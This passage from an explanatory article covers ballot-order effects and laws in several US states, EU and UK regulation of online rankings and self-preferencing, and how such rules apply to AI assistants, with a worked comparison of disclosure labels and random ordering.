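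Small effects could still matter in Florida. WLRN's *Why are Republicans listed first on Florida's ballots?* quotes the economist Darren Grant, who thinks being listed first contributed to Ron DeSantis's victory in 2018. DeSantis won by 0.4 points, so swapping the names could have reversed the result if it moved just over 0.2 points of the vote from him to his opponent. The Californian data can neither confirm nor rule out an effect that small.

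### Arizona, New Jersey and the 2026 ballots

Arizona applies the last-winner rule county by county. Under a 1979 law, the party whose candidate for governor won the most votes in a county is listed first in every partisan contest there for the next two statewide elections. Arizona Capitol Times' *Previous gubernatorial race winner in county determines ballot order, but should it?* (2024) reports that Republicans were due to be listed first in 11 of the 15 counties in 2020, including Maricopa, which has more voters than the other 14 combined.

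Democrats sued, using an estimate by Jonathan Rodden of Stanford that first place was worth 2.2 points on average and as much as 5.6. A trial judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had shown no personal injury. In *Mecinas v. Hobbs* (2022), the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal. It held that the Democratic National Committee could sue and that federal courts could decide the question, disagreeing with the Eleventh Circuit on both points. The ruling did not strike down the law, and Fischer's *Party performance decides ballot order in Arizona elections* described it as still in use in September 2026.

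In most New Jersey counties, primary ballots used to group the candidates endorsed by the local party in one row or column, called the "county line". Their rivals could end up far from other people running for the same office. In March 2024, in a suit brought by Senate candidate Andy Kim, a federal judge ordered officials to group candidates by office for that June's Democratic primary. County clerks objected that they had too little time to redesign the ballots, but the Third Circuit upheld the order. A state law signed in March 2025 ended the county line in primaries. Any advantage for candidates on the line could have come from the endorsement, the grouping or the place on the page, so it doesn't measure the effect of position alone.

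The disputed rules in Florida, West Virginia and Arizona still apply for the November 2026 elections. WLRN reports that Florida's ballots list Republicans first because DeSantis won in 2022. Republicans are also listed first in West Virginia, which Donald Trump carried in 2024. In Maricopa County, Democrats are listed first because Katie Hobbs won more votes there than Kari Lake in 2022. Each Arizona county's results in the 2026 race for governor will set its ballot order for 2028 and 2030.

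### Rules for online rankings

Unlike a ballot, which has no correct order, a search engine is meant to put some results above others. Regulators have therefore asked companies to explain their rankings or keep their own interests out of them, rather than randomise the order.

The European Union's Platform-to-Business Regulation, which took effect in July 2020, requires online marketplaces to tell sellers the main factors that determine ranking and why some matter more than others. Search engines must publish a similar description. Companies must say whether payment can improve a ranking, but they don't have to reveal their algorithms. A separate consumer rule, which took effect in 2022, extends the explanation to shoppers and bans unlabelled paid placement in search results. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the Platform-to-Business Regulation, arguing that newer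 laws include many of the same requirements.

The EU's Digital Markets Act bans the largest platforms from favouring their own services in rankings and requires them to rank on fair and non-discriminatory conditions. In March 2025 the European Commission told Google's parent, Alphabet, that in its preliminary view Google Search gave unfair prominence to the company's own services, such as shopping and hotel booking. A company can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission decides. A final finding of non-compliance can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Google argued that further changes would help large comparison sites at the expense of hotels and airlines that sell directly to customers.

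Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search in October 2025, which lets the regulator set rules for Google's conduct. In January 2026 it proposed requiring Google to show that it ranks results fairly and to give businesses an effective way to complain.

Enforcing fairness is harder than enforcing rotation, because someone has to decide where each result would have ranked without the bias. Google's hotel service might come first because Google favours its own services, or because people find it the most useful result. To find out which, regulators could require random swaps or an outcome test like the one at LinkedIn. They could not find out from a published list of ranking factors.

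### Do the rules reach AI assistants?

The Digital Markets Act defines ranking to include the prominence that virtual assistants give to goods and services, even when an assistant offers only one answer. But the Act's ban on companies favouring their own products in rankings applies only to services that the Commission has designated, and by the end of 2025 these did not include a virtual assistant. Britain's designation of Google's search services covered AI Overviews and AI Mode but left out the separate Gemini assistant. A traveller looking for hotels could therefore be protected by the British ranking rule in AI Mode but not in Gemini.

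For job candidates, the closest European rule is in the AI Act, which classes software that filters applications or evaluates applicants as high-risk. Once the relevant duties apply, the people overseeing such software must be able to recognise their own tendency to rely too much on its output. That could include a tendency to stop near the top of a list, but the Act doesn't prescribe an order or require a test of its effect. Ballot-order laws govern only official ballots, so a chatbot asked about a school board election can list the candidates in any order.

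The ranking rules don't cover a list of findings that an AI system produces for its owner's staff, because the findings are not goods or services on a marketplace. No rival seller has a reason to complain about their order, either. A company that wants protection against order effects has to set its own rule, such as showing each reviewer the findings in a different order.

### Disclosure or a random order

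Telling people how a list was made can help only if it changes what they do. Suppose a shopping assistant offers product X, worth 10 to a buyer, and product Y, worth 6. Forty per cent of buyers compare the two and choose X, while the other 60 per cent take whichever comes first, perhaps because comparing is tiresome or because they trust the assistant. Suppose also that half of the trusting buyers notice a label explaining the order and then compare the products.

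| Order | Average value if buyers are saving effort | Average value if buyers trust the order |
|---|---|---|
| Better product first | 10 | 10 |
| Worse product first, no label | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Worse product first, labelled | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| Random, no label | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Random, labelled | 8.8 | 9.4 |

A label does not help buyers who are saving effort. A random order helps in both cases if the assistant would otherwise put the worse product first, but it does harm if the assistant would have ranked the products honestly. It treats sellers equally but does not ensure that every buyer gets the better product, much as rotating names on a ballot treats candidates equally but does not make voters read further.

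Laboratory evidence supports some use of labels, but only prominent ones. Epstein and colleagues' warning banners weakened the effect of slanted search results, but a description in a marketplace's terms and conditions is much easier to miss. Disclosure also does little when people have no mistaken belief to correct, as with Fong and colleagues' random lists.

The case for randomising ballot order is strong because officials aren't supposed to recommend anyone, so a random order removes no useful advice. Shuffling search results does more harm, as Google found in tests with email and file search.

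An AI assistant could randomise the order of only those options whose scores are too close to separate reliably. If it scores two hotels at 8.1 and 8.0 and its scores are usually wrong by half a point, it could order those two at random and still list both above a hotel that scores 5. Neither hotel would then gain a lasting advantage from such a small difference. The same method could order findings of similar severity in a report, but a serious finding that the system had scored as minor would still be listed too low.
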